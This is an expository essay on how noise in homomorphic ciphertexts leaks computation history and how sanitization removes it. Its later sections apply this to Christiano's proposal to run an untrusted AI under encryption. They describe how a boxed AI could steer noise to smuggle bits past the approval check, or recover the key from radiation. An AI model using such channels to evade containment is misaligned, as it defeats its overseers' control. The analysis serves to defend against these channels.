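# Hidden information in the noise of homomorphic ciphertexts, and its removal by sanitization

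## What is an encrypted computation, and what is the noise in its output?

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it cannot read. The machine takes encrypted inputs, works on them without the secret key, and returns an encrypted result that only someone with the key can decrypt. In the schemes now in use, the result also contains a small random-looking error, called the noise, which decryption normally rounds away. But the same arithmetic produces both the noise and the answer, so the noise can depend on how the machine computed the answer. Anyone with the key can inspect the noise, so the encrypted result can give them information about the computation beyond its answer.

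A company that runs a secret program on a customer's encrypted data has reason to care about information hidden in the noise, because the customer holds the key. It also matters for a more unusual proposal to run an untrusted AI entirely under encryption and release only an answer that has passed a check.

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978, and Craig Gentry found the first scheme that could do it for any computation in 2009. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares such a scheme to a jeweller's locked glovebox, in which workers can assemble a ring through the gloves but cannot take the gold home. Given ciphertexts (encrypted messages) of m₁, …, mₖ and a function f, anyone can compute a ciphertext of f(m₁, …, mₖ). A scheme that allows this for every f is called fully homomorphic encryption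 (FHE).

Gentry also requires that decrypting the result take no more work than decrypting a fresh ciphertext. Otherwise the machine could return the inputs unchanged with a description of f, which would leave the computing to the key holder and reveal f completely. The condition rules out this trivial scheme but does not guarantee that f stays hidden. Kluczniak (2024) points out in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice* that FHE protects the client's data but not the server's own inputs or program.

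### A ciphertext and its noise

Most current schemes rest on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced. The lecture notes *The Learning with Errors Problem* present it as a system of noisy linear equations. Someone picks a secret vector s of n whole numbers modulo q (only the remainder after division by q counts) and publishes many pairs, each made up of a random vector a and the number ⟨a,s⟩ + e, where ⟨a,s⟩ = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and e is a small random error. The task is to find s. Without the errors, school algebra would recover s from about n equations. With them, each step of the elimination combines and enlarges the errors until they hide the solution, and nobody knows an efficient method when the sizes of n, q and the errors are well chosen. The encryption therefore needs the noise, because anyone could compute the key without it.

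To encrypt a message m, one of the numbers 0 to t − 1, the sender hides it in such a pair. The ciphertext is (a, b), with

b = ⟨a,s⟩ + (q/t)·m + e (mod q).

The factor q/t spaces the t possible messages evenly around the circle of numbers modulo q, like the hours on a clock face, and the noise e shifts the value slightly from its message's position. The key holder subtracts ⟨a,s⟩ from b to get (q/t)·m + e, which cryptographers call the phase. Multiplying the phase by t/q and rounding to the nearest whole number gives m if the noise is smaller than half the spacing between messages, |e| < q/(2t).

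In a small example with q = 64 and t = 4, the marks are at 0, 16, 32 and 48. The key is s = (5, 12), the random vector is a = (9, 20), the message is 3 and the noise is 2.

- Encryption: ⟨a,s⟩ = 9·5 + 20·12 = 285, which is 29 modulo 64. Then b = 29 + 48 + 2 = 79, which is 15. The ciphertext is ((9, 20), 15).
- Decryption: 15 − 29 = −14, which is 50 modulo 64. The phase is 50, and 50/16 = 3.125 rounds to 3.

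If the noise had been 9, the phase would have been 57, and 57/16 ≈ 3.56 would have rounded to 4, which is 0 modulo 4, so decryption would have given the wrong message. Real schemes use vectors with hundreds of entries and a much larger q, but the steps are the same. Rounding removes the noise from the answer but doesn't hide it from the key holder, who knows the phase 50 and the message 3 and can compute that the noise was 50 − 48 = 2.

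### Many messages in one ciphertext

Plain LWE is inefficient because it uses n + 1 numbers to encrypt a single message. The ring version (ring-LWE) replaces the vectors with polynomials that have N coefficients, where N is a power of two. One multiplies polynomials as usual and then replaces X^N with −1, which brings the product back to N coefficients. For N = 2, (1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 3 + 7X + 2X², which becomes 1 + 7X. The ciphertext formula is still b = a·s + (q/t)·m + e, but b, a, s, m and e are now polynomials. The N coefficients of m can hold N separate messages, in which case the ciphertext uses two numbers per message.

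*High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) encrypts lists of whole numbers in this way, with one number per coefficient. Decryption is exact as long as the largest coefficient of e is less than half the gap. Each coefficient has its own noise, so a ciphertext with N = 2¹¹, which Kluczniak treats as a typical size, carries 2,048 noise values even if the answer fills only one coefficient.

Attackers can also exploit the extra structure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that solves some versions of ring-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps for a ring of degree n, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers in theory, but that generic LWE, which has no ring, still does. The attack is not practical for now. According to the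 Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the US encryption and signature standards built on related lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only for rings of extremely large degree, while the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024.

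Homomorphic schemes seem somewhat more exposed in principle, because the speed-up that CIRG describes grows with the ring degree. The degree is 256 in the encryption standard and in the thousands in homomorphic schemes. Even at these larger degrees, the speed-up is still far from a usable attack.

### Computing without the key

Anyone can encrypt with the public key, which is essentially a list of encryptions of zero. The sender adds up a random selection of them and adds (q/t)·m to the b part of the sum. The machine that does the computation also needs the evaluation key, which is public too and contains encrypted pieces of the secret key.

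To add two encrypted messages, we add their ciphertexts entry by entry. The ciphertext above encrypts 3 with noise 2, and a second one, ((30, 11), 55), encrypts 2 with noise −3 under the same key. Their sum is ((39, 31), 6), with phase 15. It decrypts to 1, which is correct because 3 + 2 = 5 is 1 modulo 4. Its noise is 15 − 16 = −1, the sum of the two noises. Multiplying the first ciphertext by the constant 3 gives ((27, 60), 45), with phase 22. This also decrypts to 1, because 3·3 = 9 is 1 modulo 4, but its noise is 6.

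Multiplying two encrypted messages takes more work. Write Δ for q/t. The product of the two phases is

(Δm₁ + e₁)(Δm₂ + e₂) = Δ²m₁m₂ + Δ(m₁e₂ + m₂e₁) + e₁e₂.

Dividing the product of the two phases by Δ leaves the desired phase, Δ·m₁m₂, plus a new noise of m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + e₁e₂/Δ and further terms from wrap-around modulo q. The machine cannot compute the phases, but it can expand their product (b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) into b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s², whose coefficients it knows. The s² term does not fit an ordinary two-part ciphertext, so the machine uses an encryption of s² from the evaluation key to rewrite that term in two-part form, which adds a little more noise.

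Addition and multiplication are enough to run any program. On bits, AND(x, y) is xy, NOT(x) is 1 − x, and OR(x, y) is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A computation of T steps becomes a circuit, a fixed network of such gates, with on the order of T log T gates. Gentry points out that a fixed circuit has to process every input, since skipping some would reveal that they did not matter, and that its output length must be set in advance, so it truncates or pads the program's output.

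The noise grows with every gate, and multiplication adds more than addition does. Once the noise exceeds half the gap, decryption fails. Gentry solved this with bootstrapping, which decrypts a ciphertext under encryption. The machine holds a noisy ciphertext c and, in the evaluation key, an encryption of the secret key. Decryption is a computation on the secret key and c, so the machine can evaluate it homomorphically and get a new ciphertext of the same message. The decryption step rounds away the old noise. Evaluating it homomorphically creates new noise, but the amount depends on the decryption circuit and not on how long the earlier computation was. If the scheme can evaluate its own decryption circuit and one more gate before the noise gets too large, it can evaluate any number of gates by bootstrapping repeatedly.

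TFHE is a fast scheme for bits and small numbers. Its bootstrapping relies on the fact that, because X^N = −1, powers of X repeat after 2N steps, just as phases repeat after q. If q = 2N, the phase can therefore serve as an exponent of X. The machine starts from a polynomial whose coefficients list, up to sign, the right output for every possible phase. It multiplies this table by X^b and by encryptions of X^(−aᵢsᵢ), one for each entry of the key. This rotates the table by the phase, without revealing the phase to the machine, and moves the right output to the constant coefficient, from which the machine extracts an ordinary LWE ciphertext. Since the table can list any function of the message, one bootstrapping can also apply that function, which *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) describes as programmable bootstrapping. In Kluczniak's implementation, ordinary bootstrapping takes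 between 0.14 and 0.27 seconds.

Bootstrapping limits the size of the noise, but it does not erase all information about earlier computations. The ordinary procedure is deterministic, so the input ciphertext and the evaluation key completely determine the output ciphertext, including its noise.

### Exact and approximate answers

*The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) covers the four widely used schemes: BGV, BFV, TFHE and CKKS. The first three are exact, meaning that decryption removes the noise and returns the message itself. BFV and TFHE do this by rounding, and BGV uses an equivalent step because it stores the message in the low digits instead of the high ones.

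CKKS is an approximate scheme that works on real numbers and treats the noise as one more small numerical error, like the error in a calculator's last digits. Decryption divides the phase by the scaling factor Δ without rounding, so anyone who reads the result also sees the noise. From the phase 50 in the toy example, an exact scheme returns 3, while a CKKS-style decryption returns 3.125, and the .125 is the noise. The two approaches can be combined, as *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* does all its computing in CKKS but encrypts and decrypts discrete data in the exact form.

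### When do two noises look the same?

To state precisely that the noise reveals nothing, we need a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The usual measure is statistical distance, which for distributions P and Q is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no outcome is possible under both.

A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and a bent coin with probability 0.6. The statistical distance between the two distributions is ½(|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1.

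Suppose an observer sees one toss of a coin picked at random from these two and must guess which coin it was. The best strategy is to guess "bent" on heads and "fair" on tails, which is right 55 percent of the time, or ½ + 0.1/2. More computing power can't improve on that, and further processing of the toss can't increase the distance. When Kluczniak aims for 80 bits of statistical security, the distance is about 2⁻⁸⁰, so the observer's chance of guessing correctly is at most about ½ + 2⁻⁸¹.

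Semantic security, the standard guarantee of encryption, is weaker than a bound on statistical distance because it assumes that LWE is hard and that the attacker has only a realistic amount of computing time. Under these assumptions, an attacker who chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them can hardly do better than guess which. A new algorithm for LWE could undermine this guarantee, but not a bound on statistical distance.

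### Christiano's cryptographic box

Most uses of FHE protect someone's data from the machine that processes it. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed using it to protect the world from the data, which in his scheme is the source code of an untrusted AI.

1. Someone encrypts the AI's code, and whatever information the AI needs, with the public key.
2. A machine without the secret key runs the encrypted code. What it actually evaluates is a public interpreter, a program that takes another program as input and carries out its instructions. The AI is the input.
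3. After a fixed time the machine stops the AI and applies a check to the AI's output, still under encryption. The result is one encrypted bit.
4. The key holder decrypts the bit. If it signals approval, the key holder decrypts the answer as well, and otherwise nothing more.

Steps 3 and 4 can also merge. If the machine multiplies every bit of the answer by the check bit, a rejected answer decrypts to all zeros. In Christiano's original version, the AI had to produce the code of a second, certifiably friendly AI. The machine would run the second AI under encryption too, and the key holder would decrypt only its output. He later widened the proposal to any problem whose solution a program can verify.

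The argument that the box is secure is a short proof by contradiction. If the AI's run had an effect on the outside world that a realistic observer could detect, the observer could tell an encrypted run of the AI from an encrypted run of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. One commenter worried that the AI might still signal through the pattern of its branches, the points at which a program chooses what to do next. Gentry's fixed circuit prevents this, because the machine performs the same gates in the same order whatever the program decides. The proof assumes that LWE or its ring version is hard, so the quantum results of November 2026 are directly relevant to it, though so far only in theory.

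Other objections concerned the check. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that anyone could verify the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano agreed that the weak point was the check, not the quarantine, and suggested starting with checkers simple enough to prove correct, such as one that reports only whether the AI found a short program that predicts some physical data. Another commenter noted that a curious key holder could decrypt a rejected answer, which the encryption does nothing to prevent. Homomorphic encryption also takes far more resources than ordinary computing, by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 according to *FHE Can't Save Us*.

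Four roles matter from here on, and they fall to different parties in a cloud service and in the box.

| Role | In a cloud service | In the box | Has access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The server | The machine that runs the interpreter | Public and evaluation keys and every ciphertext, but no message and no phase |
| Key holder | The customer | A party kept apart from the evaluator | The phase of any ciphertext it decrypts, hence both message and noise |
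| Recipient | The customer | Whoever reads the approved answer | The decrypted answer, which in CKKS includes noise |
| Boxed program | None | The untrusted AI | Its own inputs and working values, but not the keys, the ciphertexts or the noise |

In the cloud service, the evaluator's program is secret, and the customer might try to learn about it. In the box, the interpreter is public and the evaluator has nothing to hide, but the boxed program might choose its working values to steer the noise, even though it never has access to the noise itself.

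Christiano told a commenter that the AI controls only what its output message decrypts to, and that it influences the world only through that message. This is true of the rounded answer in an exact scheme, but it is true of the phase only if the noise does not depend on what the program did. Different phases can decrypt to the same answer, as 15 and 22 both decrypted to 1 in the toy arithmetic above.

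## How does a computation leave traces in the noise?

The noise in a result follows from the noise in the inputs by fixed rules, and the rule for products involves the messages themselves. Errors simply add when ciphertexts do, as in the toy arithmetic. For the product of two CKKS ciphertexts that encrypt m₀ and m₁ with errors e₀ and e₁, Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), give the error

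m₀e₁ + m₁e₀ + e₀e₁ + e_mult.

This is the earlier product formula with Δ = 1, because the message here already includes the scaling factor. The term e_mult is the noise from converting the product back to two-part form, and it depends on the scheme's parameters and on the two ciphertexts.

Suppose the errors are 1 and 2, and ignore e_mult. If the messages are 300 and 400, the product of the phases is 301 × 402 = 121,002. If they are 100 and 1,200, it is 101 × 1,202 = 121,402. Both products encode 120,000, but the first has an error of 1,002 and the second an error of 1,402.

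A key holder who knows the two input errors can use the output error to narrow down the messages. The error 1,002 means that 2m₀ + m₁ = 1,000, and the answer means that m₀m₁ = 120,000. Only two pairs satisfy both equations, 300 × 400 and 200 × 600, whereas the answer alone would allow any factorization of 120,000. A second product of the same messages, with input errors 1 and 1, would identify the correct pair, since its error would be 701 for the first pair and 801 for the second.

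Ogilvie (2023) wanted to use the noise of approximate encryption to protect privacy, in place of the random noise that statisticians add to a result so that it hardly depends on any one person's record. In *Differential Privacy for Free*, she identified the noise's dependence on the underlying data as a critical barrier.

The messages account for less of a product's noise in BFV than in CKKS. According to the survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020), the largest part of a BFV product's noise comes from I₁e₂ + I₂e₁, where I counts how often b − ⟨a,s⟩ wraps around modulo q. In the toy ciphertext ((9, 20), 15), b − ⟨a,s⟩ is −270 = −14 − 4·64, so I is −4. The messages contribute less because these counts depend mainly on the random vector and the key. But the noise still contains terms that depend on the messages, and a key holder who has the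 two input ciphertexts can compute the wrap-around terms and subtract them.

### Size, pattern and exact value

The size of the noise gives a rough measure of how much computation produced a result. If the evaluator adds k ciphertexts with independent errors, the typical error grows by a factor of √k. Kluczniak and Santato use a standard deviation of 3.2 for fresh encryptions, so the noise has a standard deviation of 32 in a sum of 100 ciphertexts and 320 in a sum of 10,000. The key holder can't estimate k well from a single noise value, but a ring ciphertext with 2,048 of them is enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 1.6 percent, and therefore k to within about 3 percent.

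Multiplication leaves a stronger trace. Raising a message B with error e to the power d gives an error of about d·B^(d−1)·e, and Kluczniak and Santato note that the magnitude of the error alone reveals the circuit's size or layout. BGV keeps the noise roughly constant in size by scaling the ciphertext down to a smaller modulus after each multiplication. This doesn't hide the circuit's depth, because anyone can see the ciphertext's current modulus.

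A pattern in the noise can also reveal information about the computation. When the evaluator multiplies a ciphertext by the constant 3, every noise value becomes a multiple of 3. In the earlier toy arithmetic, this turned a noise of 2 into 6. Multiplying by −1 would have given the same answer, because 3 and −1 are equal modulo 4, but the noise would have been −2.

A key holder who knows the exact values can use ordinary algebra to recover the server's secret weights. Suppose a server computes a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the customer has sent x₁ = 10 with noise 3 and x₂ = 20 with noise −1. The answer is 120 and its noise is 1. The customer can then solve 10w₁ + 20w₂ = 120 and 3w₁ − w₂ = 1 to find w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 5. In a ring scheme, each of the 2,048 noise values supplies an equation like the second, so one answer could reveal about 2,000 weights if the server does nothing else to the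 ciphertexts.

The order of operations leaves a fainter trace. We can compute x⁴ as ((x·x)·x)·x or by squaring twice, and without e_mult both routes give the same phase, (m + e)⁴. But each multiplication adds its own e_mult, which later multiplications enlarge. If m = 10, e = 1 and e_mult is 1 each time, the first route gives a phase of 14774 and the second gives 14885.

- Multiplying by x each time gives phases of 122, 1,343 and 14,774, so the error is 4,774.
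- Squaring twice gives phases of 122 and 14,885, so the error is 4,885.

Kluczniak and Santato also point out that, for CKKS in general, the noise depends on both the polynomial and the sequence of additions and multiplications used to compute it. Their formal attack on approximate schemes uses two polynomials that agree on the chosen input but produce different errors.

### Why a fixed circuit is not enough

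Always running the same gates might avoid these leaks. *mmFHE* (2026), which describes a system for analysing encrypted radar measurements, warns that CKKS noise can vary with the path a computation takes and so reveal the condition at a branch. The system runs a fixed circuit, and the paper concludes that its noise grows identically for all inputs.

That is right for additions and for multiplications by public constants, but not for products of two encrypted values. In the 120,000 example, the same circuit, a single multiplication, produced two different errors. A fixed circuit does determine the upper bound on the noise, which anyone can calculate without the key from the circuit and the bounds on the inputs.

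To evaluate a branch, a fixed circuit computes both possible results, x and y, and selects one with an encrypted bit c by calculating y + c(x − y). If c is 0, the answer is y, but the noise still depends on the discarded value x. By the product rule, the noise is e_y + (x − y)e_c, apart from a small term and the scheme's own contribution. With y = 7, e_y = 3 and e_c = 2, the noise is 5 if x was 8 and 989 if x was 500, although the answer is 7 in both cases.

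### Products in GSW

GSW, named after Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters, is the scheme behind the encrypted key entries in TFHE's bootstrapping. Its ciphertexts are matrices. To multiply C₁ by C₂, the evaluator first splits the entries of C₂ into binary digits, written G⁻¹(C₂), so that it multiplies only by small numbers. The noise of the product is

e₁·G⁻¹(C₂) + m₁·e₂.

The message m₁ in the first ciphertext thus multiplies the error e₂ of the second, so the noise includes e₂ only when m₁ is 1. For example, let e₁ = (2, −1, 0, 1), and let one column of C₂ have the digits (1, 0, 1, 1) and the error e₂ = 5. The first term is 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the noise is 3 when m₁ = 0 and 8 when m₁ = 1. If m₂ is 0, the product is 0 in both cases, so the answer doesn't reveal m₁.

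In *Lecture 7*, Mehdipoor (2025) describes Alice, who encrypts her input, and Bob, who computes on it with a secret input y of his own. Alice knows the key and the original errors, so she may be able to learn something about y from the term in which y multiplies an error. The two factors also affect the noise differently, so swapping them changes the noise without changing the product. In *Plug-and-Play Sanitization for TFHE*, Bourse and Izabachène (2024) note that someone who has the key and knows the ciphertexts C₁ and C₂ can tell whether a result is a sum or a product, and which of the ciphertexts went into it.

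### Adding a fresh encryption of zero

*FHE Circuit Privacy Almost For Free* (Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues, 2016) gives an even simpler example. The evaluator has three encryptions of zero and returns the sum of two of them. The result decrypts to zero whichever two it picks, but the noise is the sum of their errors. If the three errors are 1, 2 and 4, the possible sums are 3, 5 and 6, so the key holder can tell from the noise which two were added.

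In this example, anyone who has seen the three ciphertexts can add them in pairs and compare the sums with the result, without needing the key. The evaluator can prevent that by adding a fresh encryption of zero to the result. The a part of the fresh encryption is uniformly random, and it stays uniformly random when any fixed vector is added to it, so the result's new a part is independent of the old one.

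The noise is another matter. The earlier toy arithmetic produced two ciphertexts of the message 1, ((39, 31), 6) with noise −1 and ((27, 60), 45) with noise 6. A fresh encryption of zero under the same key is ((22, 7), 3), with noise 1. Adding it to each gives

- ((61, 38), 9), with phase 16 and noise 0, and
- ((49, 3), 48), with phase 23 and noise 7.

If fresh noise always lies between −1 and 1, the first result has noise between −2 and 0, and the second has noise between 5 and 7. The ranges don't overlap, so the key holder can always tell the two apart. This is why Kluczniak calls the method insufficient for current schemes. The added ciphertext replaces the publicly visible randomness, but the old noise, which may depend on the circuit, stays in the sum.

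Costache, Nürnberger and Silde (2023) argue that BGV hides the circuit without flooding (adding much larger noise), at least from an observer with realistic computing power when everyone follows the protocol. BGV's scaling step may well help, since it shrinks the old noise and adds a rounding error. But additions and multiplications by constants, on their own, leave the same simple traces in BGV as in the other schemes, so their argument presumably relies on more than those operations.

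### Why bootstrapping does not reset the history

Ordinary bootstrapping is deterministic, so its output is not a fresh encryption, which would use new random numbers.

In TFHE bootstrapping, the entries of the input ciphertext's vector a determine how far each step rotates the table of outputs, and therefore which errors from the evaluation key enter the result and how they are arranged. Two ciphertexts that encrypt the same message but have different entries will generally produce outputs with different noise. The input noise is no longer a separate term added to the phase, but the output noise still depends on the input ciphertext.

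Someone who has the original ciphertexts and the evaluation key can test guesses about the server's program without understanding the noise. They list programs the server might have used, run each one with all its bootstrappings, and compare the results with the ciphertext the server returned. A match confirms the guess, and the test doesn't require the secret key. Adding a fresh encryption of zero at the end prevents a direct comparison, but someone with the secret key can still compare the noise, allowing for the small error that the fresh encryption adds.

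It is less clear how easily anyone could reconstruct an unknown program this way. In *Circuit Privacy*, a thread on the forum of Zama, a company that develops TFHE software, nmain asked whether the leak has practical consequences. The replies were that TFHE is not circuit private and that developers should not use plain TFHE for a secret circuit, even though there appeared to be no documented attack that reconstructs a circuit from TFHE noise. The weighted-sum example is much easier to attack because it has no bootstrapping between the secret weights and the returned noise.

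### What a boxed program can influence

Christiano's box encrypts the AI's code, but the code can still affect the noise. Once encrypted, the program's instructions and working values are messages, and the product rule applies to them as to any other message. Kluczniak and Santato discuss a construction in which a server encrypts its circuit and runs a public interpreter on it. They find that encrypting the circuit does not significantly reduce the noise needed to hide it, and they call the contrary belief a myth.

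The boxed program can choose those working values, but it has no access to the errors or the random vectors, so it can't deliberately produce a noise of exactly 17. In a product, it controls only the numbers that multiply the errors.

The program can still influence the size of the noise without knowing any error. Suppose the circuit multiplies each of 100 working bits by a different encrypted zero and adds up the products. The sum is zero whatever the bits are. If the program sets all the bits to 0, only the small terms and the scheme's own noise remain. If it sets them to 1, the errors of the 100 encrypted zeros typically add up to ten times the size of a single error.

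The final check in the box has the same weakness. The machine blanks out a rejected answer by multiplying each answer bit m by a check bit of 0. If we again leave out wrap-around and e_mult, the noise of the product is m·e_c + e_m·e_c/Δ, where e_c is the error of the check bit and e_m is the error of the answer bit. With Δ = 1,000, e_c = 40 and e_m = 25, the noise is 1 if the rejected bit was 0 and 41 if the rejected bit was 1. Someone who decrypts the zeros and examines their noise might recover part of the answer that the check was supposed to withhold.

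A bootstrapping after the multiplication would make this much harder to use. The program's choices would still affect the noise, but only through the digits of ciphertexts it has no access to, so it couldn't predict the effect. The program has the most direct control over operations after the last bootstrapping. How many bits it could send that way depends on how much noise the other terms add.

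## Who can read the traces, and what must sanitization hide?

Most of the traces described so far are visible only to someone who can compute the phase, which requires the secret key. What the noise reveals therefore depends on who obtains the ciphertext.

### Observers without the key

Neither the evaluator nor anyone who copies the ciphertexts it sends has the secret key. Semantic security, also called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), is the guarantee against such observers. Cryptographers define it through a game. The attacker gets the public key and the evaluation key and submits two messages of equal length, and a referee returns an encryption of one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The attacker's advantage is the probability of guessing which message was encrypted, minus ½. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has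 a noticeable advantage.

Christiano's proof for the box relies on this game. Suppose an observer without the secret key could tell from the ciphertexts whether the box was running the AI or a harmless program of the same length. An attacker could then submit the two programs as the two messages, run the public interpreter (which needs only the evaluation key) on the ciphertext that comes back, show the observer all the ciphertexts, and repeat the observer's guess. The attacker could therefore use any trace that helped the observer, in the noise or elsewhere in the ciphertexts, to break the encryption.

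The game has one ciphertext, but a 128-megabyte program encrypted bit by bit needs about a billion (2³⁰). To apply the game to the whole program, we turn the AI's encrypted code into the encrypted harmless program one ciphertext at a time. If an observer can tell the first version from the last with advantage ε, they can detect at least one of these changes with advantage ε/2³⁰ or more. An observer with an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ would thus give an attack on single bits with an advantage of 2⁻⁷⁰, and whoever sets the parameters for a box has to allow for that loss.

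IND-CPA does not protect a cloud server's secret function, because it covers only encrypted messages and the server does not encrypt the function. It therefore does not stop an outsider from running guessed functions and comparing the resulting ciphertexts with the server's, as in the bootstrapping example. The fresh encryption of zero blocks this comparison only as long as LWE is hard.

The attacker in the IND-CPA game never learns what the key holder does with a ciphertext, but in practice even one bit of that information can matter. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to search published schemes for flaws. In one scheme, the bit that reports whether decryption accepted a ciphertext also shows whether the noise is above or below a threshold.

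An outsider could use such a bit to measure the noise in the toy ciphertext ((9, 20), 15) without the key. The outsider adds a constant to the 15 and finds out whether the answer is still 3. Adding 5 brings the phase to 55, which still rounds to 3. Adding 6 brings it to 56, halfway to the next mark, and the answer changes. Since the halfway point is 8 above the mark for 3, the original noise must have been 8 − 6 = 2.

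### The key holder and the recipient

The key holder can read the noise from the phase, and can also decrypt every other ciphertext from the computation. In the box, these include the AI's code and working memory, so a key holder with access to the evaluator's storage would not need to study the noise. Christiano's guarantee therefore requires the evaluator to be well isolated from the key. He adds in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that computations with the key typically give off some radiation, and that a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might use it to recover the key.

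In an exact scheme, a recipient who gets only the rounded answer learns nothing about the noise, unless the noise is large enough to make decryption return a wrong answer.

In a cloud service this rounding protects nobody, because the customer both holds the key and receives the answer. In the box, the key holder and the recipient can be separate. A small device could hold the key, decrypt the approved answer, round it, pass the result to the recipient and delete the phase. If the device works as intended, it keeps the noise from the recipient without any sanitization.

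The noise survives in any copy of the phase or the ciphertext. A programmer might log raw phases while debugging, or an archive might keep the final ciphertext for years while the key still exists. Sanitizing the ciphertext before it reaches the device keeps the traces out of all later copies, so the recipient doesn't have to rely on anyone to delete those copies.

### Circuit privacy

Gentry introduced circuit privacy as a comparison with fresh encryption. For given keys and input ciphertexts, the evaluator's result should have nearly the same distribution as a new encryption of the answer. Izabachène (2026), in *Contributions to Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, states a version with a simulator, an efficient program that receives the answer, the input ciphertexts and the evaluation key evk, but not the function f. Its output must satisfy

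(Sim(f(m₁, …, mₖ), c₁, …, cₖ, evk), c₁, …, cₖ, sk) ≈ (Eval(evk, f, c₁, …, cₖ), c₁, …, cₖ, sk),

where sk is the secret key and ≈ means that the statistical distance is negligible. The same simulator has to work for every f in the class of functions that the scheme should hide. If an observer can't tell its output from the real result, the real result contains nothing about f beyond the answer, because the simulator managed without f. The secret key appears on both sides, so this holds even for the key holder.

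The earlier evaluator, which adds two of three encryptions of zero, fails this test. The simulator has the three ciphertexts and the answer 0, but it has to guess which pair was added, which the noise reveals. However it guesses, it picks at least one of the three pairs with probability at most 1/3, and for that pair the statistical distance is at least 2/3. A similar argument rules out any evaluator that uses no randomness, unless all functions with the same answer produce the same ciphertext.

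### Sanitization

Izabachène credits Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé with the related notion of sanitization, which concerns a single ciphertext instead of a function. A sanitization procedure takes a ciphertext c and the public keys and returns a new ciphertext. It has to meet two conditions:

- It preserves the message, so Sanitize(c) decrypts to the same message as c.
- For any two ciphertexts c and c′ of the same message, the statistical distance between Sanitize(c) and Sanitize(c′) is at most 2^(−λ), even given the secret key. The security parameter λ is a number such as 80 or 128.

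Returning c unchanged would meet the first condition, and always returning an encryption of zero would meet the second. Someone with the key could meet both by decrypting c and encrypting the message again, but meeting both without the key is difficult.

Applying such a procedure to the evaluator's final ciphertext gives circuit privacy for every function. The simulator encrypts the answer and sanitizes the resulting ciphertext. The evaluator computes f in the ordinary way, which leaves traces in the ciphertext, and then sanitizes it. Both sanitize ciphertexts of the same message, so their outputs are within 2^(−λ) of each other. The argument uses only the answer of f, so it holds however long or complicated f is.

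If the answer consists of several ciphertexts, the evaluator sanitizes each one with new random numbers and the distances add up. For 1,000 ciphertexts and λ = 80, the total is at most about 2⁻⁷⁰. The evaluator needn't sanitize intermediate ciphertexts that it keeps to itself.

The condition above is statistical. A weaker, computational version requires only that no observer with realistic computing power can tell the outputs apart. Izabachène and Bourse also considered this version, and the proof for one of their two methods assumes that ring-LWE is hard. Under such a proof, even hiding the information in the noise from the key holder relies on a lattice problem being hard, which statistical sanitization avoids.

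The definitions also differ in that Izabachène's draws the key at random, whereas Gentry's must hold for every fixed key. If one key in 2¹⁰⁰ exposed everything, the average over random keys would hardly change, but the scheme would fail Gentry's definition. This difference is harmless when an honest party generates the key, but it matters when the key holder can search for a bad one.

Izabachène's results assume an honest-but-curious setting, in which everyone generates keys and ciphertexts correctly but may later study whatever they receive. A malicious party might instead supply a specially prepared key or ciphertext, and protecting against that requires further techniques.

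### From a secret function to a secret history

Circuit privacy hides a server's function from its client. In the box, sanitization must instead hide the history of an encrypted program, which is one of the public interpreter's inputs.

Taken literally, the simulator definition of circuit privacy is useless here. If the interpreter is the only function in the class, the simulator can run it on the input ciphertexts it receives and produce exactly what the evaluator produces. Even a scheme with no protection therefore satisfies the definition, however much the noise depends on the program. Gentry's comparison with a fresh encryption avoids this gap, because a fresh encryption of the answer carries no trace of the inputs either. Sanitization avoids it too, since the simulator in Izabachène's version receives only the message and the evaluation key.

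So we want sanitization for the box, and its central guarantee carries over well. Suppose two AIs, or two runs of one AI trying to send different secrets, arrive at the same answer. Their final ciphertexts may have very different noise. After sanitization with λ = 80, a key holder who receives one of the two can guess which run it came from with probability at most ½ + 2⁻⁸¹ of being right. The bound holds for any pair of ciphertexts with the same message, even the worst pair a very capable program could arrange, so we don't need to estimate the program's capability. The bound does require the sanitizer's random numbers to be independent of anything the program can influence.

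The honest-but-curious setting also allows for a hostile boxed program, since it assumes honesty only of whoever generates the keys, encrypts the program and runs the evaluator. A hostile program can choose its working values, but it cannot forge a key or create a malformed ciphertext because it never handles keys or ciphertexts.

The evaluator should sanitize the answer after multiplying it by the check bit. In the earlier example of a rejected answer, this multiplication left a noise of 1 or 41, depending on the bit that the check was supposed to withhold. Both cases are encryptions of zero after the multiplication, so sanitizing them at that point makes them almost indistinguishable. If the evaluator sanitizes earlier, the multiplication can put the trace back.

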